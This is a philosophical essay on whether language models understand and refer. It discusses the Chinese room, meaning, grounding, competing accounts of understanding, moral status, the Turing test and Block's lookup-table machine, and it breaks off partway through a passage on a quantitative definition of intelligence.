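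Mollo and Millière think a language model's states can meet both conditions too. They point to the later stage of training, in which people judge a model's answers. Suppose the judges mark the model down for saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training then favours internal states that lead the model to say "Canberra", and it does so because Canberra is the capital. They also suggest that predicting text may be enough in some limited areas, and cite research on models' internal workings as evidence.

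Judges may reward whatever they believe or enjoy reading. If they share a mistake, training will favour it, so the state's function might be to track their approval rather than the truth. This is less of a worry when an automatic check determines the reward, for example by running the model's code to see whether it works.

Even if the account is right, it sets a low standard for reference. A frog's cells meet it, so a state can refer to something even in a system that doesn't understand much.

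### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's outputs mean anything. They argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right sort of intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the claim about intentions by returning to Sita and the window. This time, a cricket bat is stuck there. Sita mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say her statement was false, because she meant the animal. So her intention helps to settle what the sentence meant, even when her listeners have good reason to take it differently.

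They extend the point to words that aren't obviously ambiguous. Like the C on a tap, a word has no meaning from its shape alone, so something else must make it a word of one language and not another. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about a car in Britain.

They don't require speakers to think about any of this, since small children talk well without doing so. An intention can be *implicit*. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that is enough for her to mean the animal.

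In their view, language models don't have even implicit intentions, for several reasons:

- The software splits text into tokens by how often strings of letters occur, so a token may not be a meaningful unit at all.
- The word "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- Training teaches a model only to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about tokens.
- A model picks each token partly at random, and may give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions.

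They contrast this with Sita, who gives someone directions from Jackson Heights to New York University by remembering where the F train goes. They think a language model that gives the same directions has no memories of the train or of New York, only of which tokens occur together.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that we learn things from chatbots all the time, but they say that we supply the meaning. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence about a bat, a passer-by would read it as one, although the ant said nothing. They call this "ersatz" meaning, and think that pretending a chatbot means what it writes is often a good way to learn something true.

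Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but makes copies that mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves what the author meant, whereas a language model writes new sentences. They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members produced the same text as English speakers, a model trained on that text would have the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English. They argue that the meanings therefore made no difference to the model.

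The best counter-argument is that even by their definition of an implicit intention, language models can have one. "Bat" starts out with the same vector every time, but the network then repeatedly changes that vector to take account of the surrounding words. Schüle gives the example of "play", which ends up with one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". If you ask a chatbot which mammals can fly, its internal state at the word "bat" will differ from its state at the same word in a conversation about cricket, and the difference affects whether it goes on to mention wings or willow. These two states are very like Sita's two concepts, each of which can lead her to say "bat".

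Something may still have to make a model's words English, but it needn't be the model's own intention. A railway station display that reads "Platform 4" has no intentions, yet it can be wrong, because the people who installed it meant it to tell passengers in English where to go. A chatbot's developers also mean it to write English. Together, their intention and the model's changing internal state seem to do most of what Sita's intentions did.

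The rest of their case is less troubling. Evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but that doesn't mean all our beliefs are about descendants. Developers can also turn off the randomness, and the model will still write about bats.

The English* example would also apply to people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a chemical other than H₂O. In an age before chemistry, a woman there could have thoughts that matched yours in every detail you could notice, but her word "water" would still refer to the other liquid. Nobody concludes that her words are meaningless. What they refer to depends partly on things outside her head, and what a language model's words refer to could depend on the model's history in the same way.

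So Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't shown that the outputs are meaningless. If the counter-argument works, a chatbot's sentence about bats really is about bats. But the chatbot might still not understand it, just as Sita could pass on a message about a bat without knowing which kind it was.

### Comparing people's and models' ratings of words

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues tried to measure what a system misses if it learns only from text. They compared how people and language models rated about 4,442 words.

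The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses, including touch, smell and sensations inside the body. They also rated how much they use each of five body parts, such as the hands or the mouth, when they deal with it. "Perfume" should score high for smell, for example, and "kick" for the legs.

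Xu and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google for the same ratings. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory qualities, less close on the senses, and least close on body movements. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on qualities related to vision.

We would expect this pattern if people leave a lot out when they write. Everyone who has used a screwdriver knows what it does to the wrist, so hardly anyone describes it. But this doesn't mean the models failed to understand the words. Someone born without a sense of smell might also give odd ratings for "perfume", and would still know what it is, who wears it and why it can be a risky present.

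Training on images probably helped. Newer models usually differ from older ones in much more than whether they were trained on images, but a general improvement wouldn't explain an advantage in visual qualities in particular. The models in the study date from 2022 and 2023, and later ones may do better.

### What images and actions add

Many models that people now call language models learn from more than language. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) in some contexts uses the term for models that also process images and commands to other software. Typically, the software cuts a picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector, which the network processes along with the vectors for words. Training on pictures with captions brings the vector for "horse" closer to those for pictures of horses.

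The fourth premise of the octopus argument is false for these models. They also have an advantage over the man with the dictionary, who would need only some words to get their meaning from outside the dictionary. If pictures can give "horse" and "stripes" their meaning, text can supply the meaning of "zebra", as Harnad proposed. Pictures also give a model another way to tell the two kinds of bat apart, since photographs show one with wings and the other with cricketers.

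Searle's reply to the robot still applies, because the pictures reach the network as numbers, and a man could do the arithmetic without knowing that they came from a camera. Mollo and Millière also doubt that pictures settle the matter. They argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which depends on what a model's internal state carries information about and why training kept that state. On their view, a model trained only on text could refer to horses, and a model with a camera might fail to.

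A system that can act can also make mistakes and find out about them. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use that feedback to change what they do. Suppose a model tries to book a seat on the 9.15 to Leeds and the railway's website reports that the train is full. Searle would call this message more Chinese symbols, because it is also text. But the message depends on how many people have bought tickets for that train, which the model couldn't have learned from anything written before the tickets went on sale.

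A robot that picks up a cup gets more direct feedback. If it grips too loosely, the cup falls, regardless of what people have written about cups. Xu and colleagues found this sort of knowledge the hardest to recover from text, and a robot could learn some of it by dropping things. But Harnad, who did more than anyone to make grounding a requirement, argued in 2012 that even a robot that connected all its symbols to the world could still lack the feeling of understanding them.

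## What does it take to understand rather than to imitate?

When people say that a machine "only imitates", they can mean three different things:

- Its outputs match those of a person who understands.
- Its training rewarded it for matching text that people wrote.
- The process inside it merely reproduces patterns, with no understanding behind them.

Only the last of these rules out understanding, and neither of the others implies it.

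People who understand something also give matching answers, as Searle does when he answers questions in English in his room. So even if Searle is right that matching answers don't guarantee understanding, they aren't evidence against it.

A neural network trained to predict the next word does more than look up what people usually wrote next, which is roughly what older language models did. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words, and a hundred trillion words of training text contain at most about 10¹⁴ of them. Most of the 10⁵⁰ are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber anything people have written down. According to Schüle, the older models therefore typically looked back only about three words, whereas a neural network can compute probabilities for sequences that were not in its training text.

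Children learn to talk partly by copying adults, and nobody concludes that they never understand a word. Training rewards a language model for predicting text well, however it does so. One way to predict what follows "17 × 23 =" is to multiply. This doesn't show that a model has found a method as good as multiplication, since it may have picked up thousands of shortcuts that usually work. Developers also reward models for being right, which isn't imitation. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist who studies the insides of neural networks, says the mystery is how they come to do so well.

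### Three explanations of why ice floats

Water expands by about 9 per cent when it freezes, so ice weighs less than the same volume of water. Suppose that three speakers give this explanation:

- Nadia, a twelve-year-old pupil, gives it in her own words after a science lesson.
- Tom, a tourist in Helsinki, reads it aloud in Finnish from an unusually thorough phrasebook. He knows no Finnish and has never wondered why ice floats.
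- A language model writes it in reply to a user's question.

Understanding a sentence is different from understanding the fact it states, and Tom does neither. A physics teacher using his phrasebook would know why ice floats but have no idea what she had just said.

Now someone asks whether an ice cube would float in pure alcohol. It would sink, because alcohol is less dense than ice. Nadia can work this out once she knows how dense alcohol is, while Tom can answer only if the phrasebook has a page on it. A good chatbot will get it right, but this is a popular classroom demonstration, so the answer may appear many times in its training data.

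### Understanding as an ability

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the gaps were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may just have thought "that's easy". Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding itself, since the formula could occur to someone who didn't know how to use it. We are entitled to say that the man understood mostly because he can continue the series.

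The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle took a similar view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He treated understanding as a kind of knowing how, more like being able to play chess than like a private event in the mind. On this view, Nadia understands why ice floats because she can explain it, answer the question about alcohol, and see what is wrong when a classmate says that ice floats because it's cold.

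Dennett applies the same approach to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we credit people, animals and machines with beliefs because this lets us predict what they will do, and he denies that people have an original kind of intentionality that machines lack. On his view, a model knows that ice is lighter than water, in the only sense of knowing there is, if assuming that it knows this is the best way to predict its answers.

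Understanding a sentence also includes seeing what the speaker left out. If a manager's only praise for a colleague is that he is always on time, the listener gathers that the manager doesn't think much of him. Van Duijn and colleagues report that language models draw many inferences of this kind, and ask whether a model that can do so understands what it reads. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability would say that such a model has at least part of it, unlike Tom, who couldn't draw these inferences in Finnish.

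The main difficulty is deciding how much ability is enough for understanding. Tom's phrasebook could have pages on alcohol, frozen ponds and burst pipes, and he could use it to answer any fixed list of questions without understanding any of them. Wittgenstein describes a related case, in which a pupil learns to add 2 each time and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Any finite run of correct answers is therefore compatible with having grasped the wrong rule.

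We accept this uncertainty about people because a child who correctly answers ten varied questions about ice rarely turns out to have had something bizarre in mind. Our experience with people is a poorer guide to language models, which can answer ten such questions correctly and then fail one that no person who had answered those ten would miss.

### Understanding as having the right representations

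The functionalist Georges Rey accused Searle of ignoring most of what functionalism has to offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rey holds that a person's states get their meaning from how they are organised computationally and from their causal relations to the world. On this view, Nadia understands ice because she has internal states that represent ice, water, weight and volume, and uses them to work out her answers.

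Suppose her teacher persuades her, wrongly, that water shrinks when it freezes. She will then expect ice cubes to sink, ponds to freeze from the bottom up, and pipes to survive a cold winter. These answers all change together because they depend on one belief. If someone tears a page out of Tom's phrasebook, he loses one answer and the others stay unchanged.

This is the best argument for the representational account. The account explains why Nadia's answers to new questions are good, which the ability account leaves unexplained. It also gives functionalists a reason to agree with Searle that good conversation isn't enough, since they care about how a system produces its answers. Bau asks what information a neural network holds and what information it uses. Both questions matter, because a network could hold information about the weight of ice without using it in what it wrote.

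An AI can also give good answers without a coherent picture of its subject. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa discusses an AI that gives directions around Manhattan. He says it was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn", and so had no real conception of the place. In Vafa's view, understanding requires a consistent model of the world.

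That may be asking too much. Many people who find their way to work every day would draw a map of their city in which the streets didn't meet. But it's also easy to ask too little. Schank claimed that SAM understood stories, by which he meant that it could build a causal chain representing what had happened in each one. SAM did that, yet by 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank himself held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". The chief weakness of the representational account is that nobody has said exactly which representations, used in which ways, are enough for understanding.

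*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that understanding language requires abstract representations of concepts and their relations, and that these are "evidently missing" from the architecture of current models. But an architecture is only the layout of the network before training. Designers don't build concepts such as ice into it, so we have to examine the trained network to find out whether training has produced them.

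### Understanding as conscious experience

On neither of these accounts does Nadia have to feel anything. Some philosophers think that they therefore leave out what matters most.

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences. In the lecture abstract *Cognitive phenomenology*, Strawson calls the experience of words as meaning something "meaning-experience". Terence Horgan ties meaning to consciousness even more closely, a view summed up in the title of his 2013 paper, "Original Intentionality Is Phenomenal Intentionality". On this view, a conscious thought is about something in its own right, and anything else is about something only in a borrowed way.

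Strawson's example shows that understanding makes a difference to experience, at least in people. It takes more to show that the experience *is* the understanding, or that nobody could understand without it. David Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, tries to supply part of this by asking what separates grasping a fact from merely believing it. He gives several examples:

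- You check every step of a proof and know that the conclusion follows, but you don't see why. After going through it many times, you suddenly see it.
- You know that the Sun's volume is about 1,300,000 times the Earth's. You grasp this better when you picture a basketball next to an apple seed.
- Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. She grasps them only when a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, and then she quits.
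- Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but grasps it fully only when she goes outside and sees something red.

Bourget argues that in each case the person gains a better grasp of something she already believed, and he considers two explanations. According to the inferential theory, the belief starts to play a larger part in her reasoning and decisions. According to the phenomenal theory, which Bourget prefers, the difference is in her conscious experience. Nadia might change in this way too. She could repeat her teacher's explanation for a week, then find a full bottle cracked in the freezer and suddenly see what "expands" has to do with it.

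Bourget's examples don't all support his theory equally well. Jane's case fits the inferential theory at least as well, because the change was that she acted on what she knew. Mary's case supports the phenomenal theory best. Bourget quotes Knut Nordby, who saw no colours and had studied how colour vision works. Nordby wrote that nothing in his theoretical knowledge could help him "to understand the true nature of colours". Experience plainly matters when the thing to be understood is an experience, but the reason ice floats is not an experience.

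### How Searle's conclusion moved from understanding to consciousness

Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding and intentionality, and mentions consciousness only in passing. Thirty years later, he wrote that the Chinese room had shown that running a program "is not by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this later claim. Chalmers thinks consciousness was the real issue for Searle, who came to hold that a state can't be about anything in its own right unless it is at least potentially conscious.

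Even if Searle was right that understanding requires consciousness, showing that a program doesn't produce understanding would leave open whether it produces consciousness. A system that doesn't understand Chinese might still be conscious, as dogs are, and as the man in the room is while he shuffles symbols.

Searle could change the story so that the man runs a program simulating a Chinese speaker with toothache and feels no pain himself. But his critics would again reply that the pain might belong to someone other than the man. Searle could also appeal to his biological naturalism, but that is a separate theory, which the Chinese Room doesn't establish.

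Dennett thought that Searle had confused the claim that you can't get meaning from syntax with the claim that you can't get *consciousness* of meaning from syntax. Someone could accept the second claim and deny the first, and would then expect a computer to understand Chinese without being aware that it did.

### Can there be understanding without experience?

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He uses Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once, such as for reasoning and speech. Masley says that where understanding does depend on consciousness, it depends on access consciousness, and that current AI models can reproduce this. He doesn't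 claim that they have experiences.

This view has some everyday support, since Nadia still understands why ice floats when she is asleep or thinking about football. Bourget can reply that her understanding consists in a disposition to grasp why it floats when she needs to. That's a fair answer, but it makes experience matter only at certain moments, and even then it isn't clear what the experience contributes. Most people feel that they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. If people can have this feeling without understanding, then understanding can't consist in the feeling, though it could still require it.

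Philosophers also disagree about what the experience is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, sceptics think that a conscious thought seems to have a feeling of its own only because inner speech and mental images come with it. If so, Jacques may have different images and inner speech from Jack, but his understanding adds no feeling. *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology* notes that hardly anyone in this debate denies that thinking and understanding come with experience. The dispute is over what kind of experience it is and what role it plays.

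One of Bourget's own examples poses a problem for the view that understanding requires experience. He says he can know that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and calculate with that figure, without really grasping it, because changing it to 10¹⁹ would make no real difference to what goes through his mind. With large numbers, he suggests, we mostly grasp only symbols and rules, which let us "emulate thinkers that grasp these facts". This is very close to what happens in the Chinese room. Yet astronomers, who work with such numbers, are the people we expect to understand the Sun. Either they understand it much less than we thought, or a good deal of scientific understanding consists in handling symbols well.

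Two academic works also separate understanding from experience:

- Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, distinguish the structure of meaning from conscious access to it. They argue that people who deny understanding to language models often just assume that it requires experience.
- *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied understanding of someone with experiences. It denies that language models have the second kind.

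A defender of Strawson or Horgan can reply that "functional understanding" is just another name for imitation. On this view, if the model has no conscious experience, its sentence about ice is no more a thought about ice than Tom's Finnish is. The reply depends on the premise that only experience can make a state be about something, so it has force for people who already believe that. But the reasons for doubting the premise are at least as good as the reasons for holding it. For a fact like why ice floats, the case for understanding without experience seems stronger.

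### Why understanding wouldn't settle moral status

Even if someone proved that a language model understands why ice floats, it wouldn't follow that we could wrong it by switching it off. A being has moral status if how we treat it matters for its own sake, and many philosophers think moral status depends on whether the being can feel pleasure or suffer.

A contributor to a discussion with Harnad at Consciousness Online (2011) argued that something needs feelings to be a proper object of moral concern, but not to use words meaningfully. His example was a robot shopping assistant. He would be upset if someone took it apart, as he would if someone took apart his car. The robot might even defend itself, because a sensible designer would build that in, but if it has no feelings, it can't be afraid or miserable.

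Conversely, a being can have moral status without understanding. A newborn baby understands nothing about ice, but its pain still matters.

Understanding would be more closely linked to moral status if it required experience, because proof that a model understands would then also be proof that it is conscious. That would be a serious reason to worry about how we treat the model, though it wouldn't show whether anything felt good or bad to it. Some philosophers think that having desires is enough for moral status even without feelings, but understanding something, such as why ice floats, is not the same as having a desire.

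It's easy to switch accounts of understanding halfway through an argument. A researcher might show that a model can answer any question about ice, conclude that it understands, and then say that anything that understands must be conscious. But the tests showed understanding only as an ability, and the last step requires understanding that includes experience, which nobody has tested for. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models can detect their own internal states, avoids this mistake. It says that its results could arguably be evidence for a form of access consciousness, but that they don't directly bear on phenomenal consciousness.

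### Several kinds of understanding, and none at all

Perhaps these philosophers are not all describing the same thing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer gave an early statement of this view in the debate over language models in their 2023 paper "The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models". They proposed that researchers should study distinct modes of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. Mitchell still thinks that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a model could understand in a different way from us.

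People can agree on what physicists do with quantum mechanics and disagree about whether it counts as understanding. In *Understanding Understanding* (2021), Harnad says that to understand something is to have a correct causal explanation of it that is grounded in the real world. He thinks physicists don't understand quantum mechanics by that standard, because they can only do the calculations and predict the results. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder describes physicists in much the same way, but she counts this ability as understanding and says that chatbots understand some of what they write in the same sense. Nadia meets Harnad's standard for ice. A language model that has the explanation but has never been near any ice meets his requirement for a causal explanation but not his requirement for grounding.

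The psychologist Steven Pinker concluded that Searle was merely exploring facts about the English word "understand", and that nothing scientific was at stake. Masley disagrees, because people draw conclusions from the word. Those who say that AI can't really think often infer that it will never discover anything new, or that it can't make plans and so isn't very dangerous. Neither conclusion follows if they mean only that AI has no experiences.

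In 1980, Searle answered the point that understanding comes in kinds and degrees with "of course, of course." He said he needed only clear cases in which someone understands and clear cases in which nobody does. He is right that such cases exist even if the concept is vague. Tom, for example, doesn't understand his Finnish sentence at all, and that doesn't depend on how we define understanding.

But Tom is a clear case because he doesn't understand the sentence on any of the accounts. He can't use it, has no representation of what it says, and has no experience of its meaning. Nadia is an equally clear case of understanding. The language model is less clear. It can answer many questions that Tom can't, but it may or may not have the right representations, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it has experiences. It could describe the moment when everything fell into place, but this might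 not show that it had such an experience, because its training text includes thousands of people's descriptions of such moments. Whether Searle is right that a computer's understanding is also zero therefore depends on which account is correct, and so does the kind of evidence that could show him to be wrong.

| Account | Evidence that a speaker understands why ice floats | Evidence that the speaker doesn't |
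|---|---|---|
| Ability | Good answers to unfamiliar questions about ice, and spotting a bad explanation | Failure as soon as the question departs from familiar wording |
| Internal representations | A state that represents ice as lighter than water, and related answers that all change when that state changes | A separate shortcut for each question, so that changing one leaves the others alone |
| Conscious experience | Signs that the speaker has experiences, including one of seeing why ice floats | Good reason to think that the speaker has no experiences |
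| Several kinds and degrees | Any of the above, reported separately and with how far it goes | Failure on every count, as with Tom |

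## Could a system that only imitates pass every behavioural test?

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but he thought no machine could arrange its words to suit whatever anybody said to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that some people see this as an early version of Turing's test, and that the name "Turing test" can also cover behavioural tests for minds in general. Searle's story assumes a perfect Chinese conversation, so it doesn't show that a system without understanding could produce one.

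### Turing's oral examination

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he wouldn't accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew it had done so. A machine that only signalled pleasure wouldn't impress him, because he thought such signalling was "an easy contrivance".

Turing replied that, by this standard, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that another person thinks only by being that person. Two people who accepted this standard could each insist that only they had thoughts. Turing remarked that, instead of arguing about it endlessly, we usually follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

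Turing also pointed out that examiners already play a version of his game. In a viva voce, or oral examination, they test whether a candidate understands something or has learned it parrot-fashion. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call this "an easy contrivance". He thought the phrase better suited a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

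Oral examinations work because each question can depend on the last answer, so a candidate can't rehearse every answer. But examiners also rely on knowing what students are like, and a machine might pass in a way no student could.

Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still fail his test because it was bad at imitating people. He also granted that consciousness was mysterious in some way, but he didn't think the mystery had to be solved before his question could be answered. He noticed that people are unimpressed by a machine's abilities once they hear how it works, because any mechanical method seems "rather base" to them. Searle's change of mind about the robot when he learned that it ran a program looks like an example, although he had an argument for it.

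### How do we know that other people understand?

At Yale, Searle heard a version of Turing's point that he called the other-minds reply. According to this reply, behaviour is your only evidence that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves just as well, you have to say that it understands too.

Searle answered the other minds objection in a single paragraph. He said the problem was what he was attributing to other people when he said they had mental states, not how he knew they had them. He argued that it couldn't be just computation and the right output, because these can occur without the mental state. He accused his critics of feigning anaesthesia, and said that the study of the mind assumes that minds exist and can be known, as physics does with physical objects.

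Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, says that opponents of the Turing test think of intelligence as something like a bad cold, while supporters think of it as more like fluency in Italian. Peter can cough and stay in bed to get out of school without having a cold, because a cold also requires a germ. But if Pietro has chatted to you in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say that he's only faking fluency to win a scholarship. Searle's answer assumes that understanding is like the cold. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability will say that it's like the Italian, and that Searle hasn't identified anything else that the behaviour could be a symptom of.

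Even people who side with Searle on this can find his answer too short, because it doesn't explain how to judge a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several complaints:

- Suppose aliens land and talk to us. Our evidence that they understood would be the same as our evidence about a talking robot. What we take for granted about our own species doesn't help with either, and it could be false.
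- We may take it for granted only because it lets us predict people and deal with them. It might be just as useful with computers.
- It isn't clear that we are attributing a conscious state at all. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you say 12, but what you consciously heard was a question about 10 and 14. Nobody else could notice, and people taught you arithmetic by correcting your answers, not your experiences.
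- If understanding makes no difference to behaviour, natural selection couldn't have favoured people who had it over people who only seemed to.

Searle has a reasonable answer to the last of these. Evolution selected hearts for pumping, but they also make a sound, because in animals like us the pumping and the sound have the same cause. Brains might likewise produce understanding along with sensible talk, while a computer might produce only the talk.

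This also suggests a way out of the choice Turing gave Jefferson, which was to accept the test or doubt that anyone else thinks. You have more evidence that your neighbour thinks than her conversation, because she has a brain like yours and grew up much as you did. So you can consistently believe that she thinks and still want more evidence from a machine. But this reasoning won't help you with the aliens, whose brains may be nothing like ours.

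### A machine that looks up every reply

Nobody has written the rule book in Searle's room, so it's hard to say how much happens inside the room. The machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which philosophers now call Blockhead, is much easier to judge. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already mentioned the idea in 1956.

Imagine a vast team of programmers who write out every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks all make sense. To give that side a definite personality, they answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They record all these conversations on tape, and the machine uses them like this:

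1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. The machine gives a sensible reply to anything the judge types, but it only matches sentences and copies them out. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation.

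Block rejected the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argued that if people gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did much to produce it.

Block also gives the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He has Black on one board and White on the other. When the first grandmaster moves, Jones makes the same move against the second, then copies the second grandmaster's reply back to the first board. He got the trick from a comic book. Once we know this, his moves are no longer evidence that he is clever, because they only reflect other people's cleverness. Block thinks the same is true of his machine's conversation.

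Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), disagrees with Block and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it isn't intelligent. For example, the machine can't continue the conversation after its hour of recordings runs out. Block answered a similar complaint by saying that no human could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. But people stop because they get tired or die, while the machine stops because it only ever had the recordings. Explaining this difference requires describing what goes on inside, as Block says we must.

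### How large the table would have to be

Suppose the conversation is only 100 words long, counting both sides, and everyone keeps to a vocabulary of 1,000 words. There are 1,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible strings is

1,000¹⁰⁰ = (10³)¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰.

Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10²⁰⁰ sensible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one conversation stored on every atom, the programmers would need about 10¹²⁰ universes.

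| Conversation | Possible strings |
|---|---|
| 100 words of Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words | about 10²⁹³ |
| 100 words, from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ |
| 100 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| An hour of 100 sentences, on Block's rough guess that 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

Block knew that the table would be impossibly large and said it didn't matter. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, so one imaginary counterexample refutes it. Block is right about this, and anyone who says that good conversation is all there is to intelligence has to explain why the table isn't a counterexample.

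But the example shows much less about real machines. If a stranger answers your questions sensibly for an hour, you can be certain they aren't looking up the answers in a complete table, because there isn't room for one. Block did suggest that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so a head-sized tape could hold all the strings there. He seems to have been half joking, since he also imagined electron-sized creatures doing the recording.

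His other, more practical suggestion is that the machine needs to do only as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and rambles. A small table and some tricks might be enough to imitate such a person. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA (1966) used tricks to imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for key words and turned the user's remarks into questions, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A short chat with an uncritical judge is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, even though Blockhead can't exist.

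### What a long test can rule out

Shieber accepts Block's logical point and gives a simpler example, a monkey at a typewriter that happens to hit the right keys throughout the conversation. A longer test makes this less likely but never impossible. Shieber therefore proposes to treat a pass as statistical rather than logical proof, which he thinks makes no practical difference. Turing had a similar idea in a 1952 BBC discussion, where he proposed a jury that would judge many times and sometimes face a real man, so that it couldn't simply answer "machine" every time.

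Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose a friend says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola, and you can't. You toss a coin behind a screen to decide which brand to pour, then ask her which it is. If she is guessing, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right once, but only about a 1 in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. If she does get twenty right, you have strong evidence of an ability you couldn't observe directly.

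The judge in a Turing test can do the same to a lookup table. Suppose that each word the judge types is as hard to guess as a random choice from 32 equally likely words, which allows for English being fairly predictable. After 54 words there are 32⁵⁴, or about 10⁸¹, things the judge might have typed, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After 60 words, even a table with one entry per atom would have less than a one in ten billion chance of containing what the judge had typed. Most people can type 60 words in a couple of minutes, so even Turing's five-minute test is long enough. But the judge has to be unpredictable, because any table would include common openings such as "Hi, how are you?"

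Shieber says only that Block's argument gives us no reason to deny that whatever passes is intelligent. He doesn't claim to have proved that it is, and he says some other argument might give us a reason to deny it.

### A rule book that has to calculate

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses arithmetic to draw a similar conclusion about Searle's rule book. A Chinese speaker can ask the man to multiply any two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. The rule book has a finite number of pages, so it can't list all the answers and must contain rules for working them out.

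Passing the Turing test doesn't require answering every sum correctly. If a rule book imitates a person, its replies can include a complaint that a sum is too long, or a wrong answer like the one in Turing's own example. But the argument against a table of answers doesn't need infinitely many questions. There are about 10⁸⁰ pairs of forty-digit numbers, and a patient person with a pencil can add any of them in a few minutes. A rule book that could also add any of them would need a method such as carrying, because a table of all the answers wouldn't fit in the universe.

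Choi turns this into a definition. He compares how many independent answers a system can give with how long a description of the system has to be:

*I* = log *N* / *C*

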